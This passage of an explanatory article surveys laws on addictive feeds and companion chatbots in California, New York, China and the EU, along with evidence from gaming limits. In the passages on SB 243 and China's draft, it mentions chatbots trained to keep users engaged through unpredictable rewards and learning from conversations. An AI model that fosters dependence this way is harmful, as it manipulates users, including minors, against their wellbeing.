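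The law defines an addictive feed mainly by whether it uses information about the user to select posts that other users have made or shared, not by what the feed optimises. A personalised feed designed to help teenagers sleep could therefore count as addictive, while one that showed everybody the same irresistible videos might not. This definition makes the law easier to enforce, because a regulator doesn't have to prove what an algorithm is for, but it targets the harm crudely.

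Courts have blocked parts of the law, including its limits on notifications at night and during school hours. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the main rule on feeds stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges, so the law's effect on the biggest feeds depends partly on those cases.

California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires companies to:

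- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and publish it;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors.

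People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them. From July 2027, companies must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to stop their chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law regulates what a chatbot tells people and how it handles a crisis, but companies can still train it to keep people coming back. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind adults as well as children that a companion isn't human. Judging by TikTok's experience, a reminder every three hours probably won't reduce use much.

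### China and the European Union

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025 that went further than California's law. The draft prohibited companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required them to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let users leave easily.

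The draft also barred companies from training on users' conversations without separate consent. This would directly interrupt the training loop, because a chatbot can't learn what keeps people talking from conversations its makers can't use. But the draft's requirement that companies detect dependence would reduce privacy, since they would have to monitor people's emotions to comply.

The European Union has no specific law against addictive design, but its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. These platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, first acted on addiction in a case about TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for tasks such as watching videos and liking posts. TikTok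 withdrew the rewards programme from the EU and promised not to bring it back, a promise the Commission made legally binding in August 2024.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app also broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, and said that TikTok had failed to consider signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. It also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. If the Commission confirms them in a final decision, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

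The European approach comes closest to regulating harm itself, because a company has to show that its safeguards work. It is also slow. The Commission announced these findings two years after it opened its investigation of TikTok's main app in February 2024.

### Evidence that legal limits work

There seems to be no published evaluation of whether any of these laws has reduced addiction or dependence, and most are too new for one. Some limits on video games are older. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. In a 2023 study, David Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. But the data didn't identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall in heavy gaming among children.

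In 2011, South Korea began blocking children under 16 from online games between midnight and six in the morning. Researchers found that the law had very little effect on how long teenagers slept, and the government abolished it after ten years. Teenagers could use an adult's account or switch to something the law didn't cover, such as games on their phones. A limit on companion chatbots could fail the same way if children moved to a general-purpose chatbot and asked it to play the same character.
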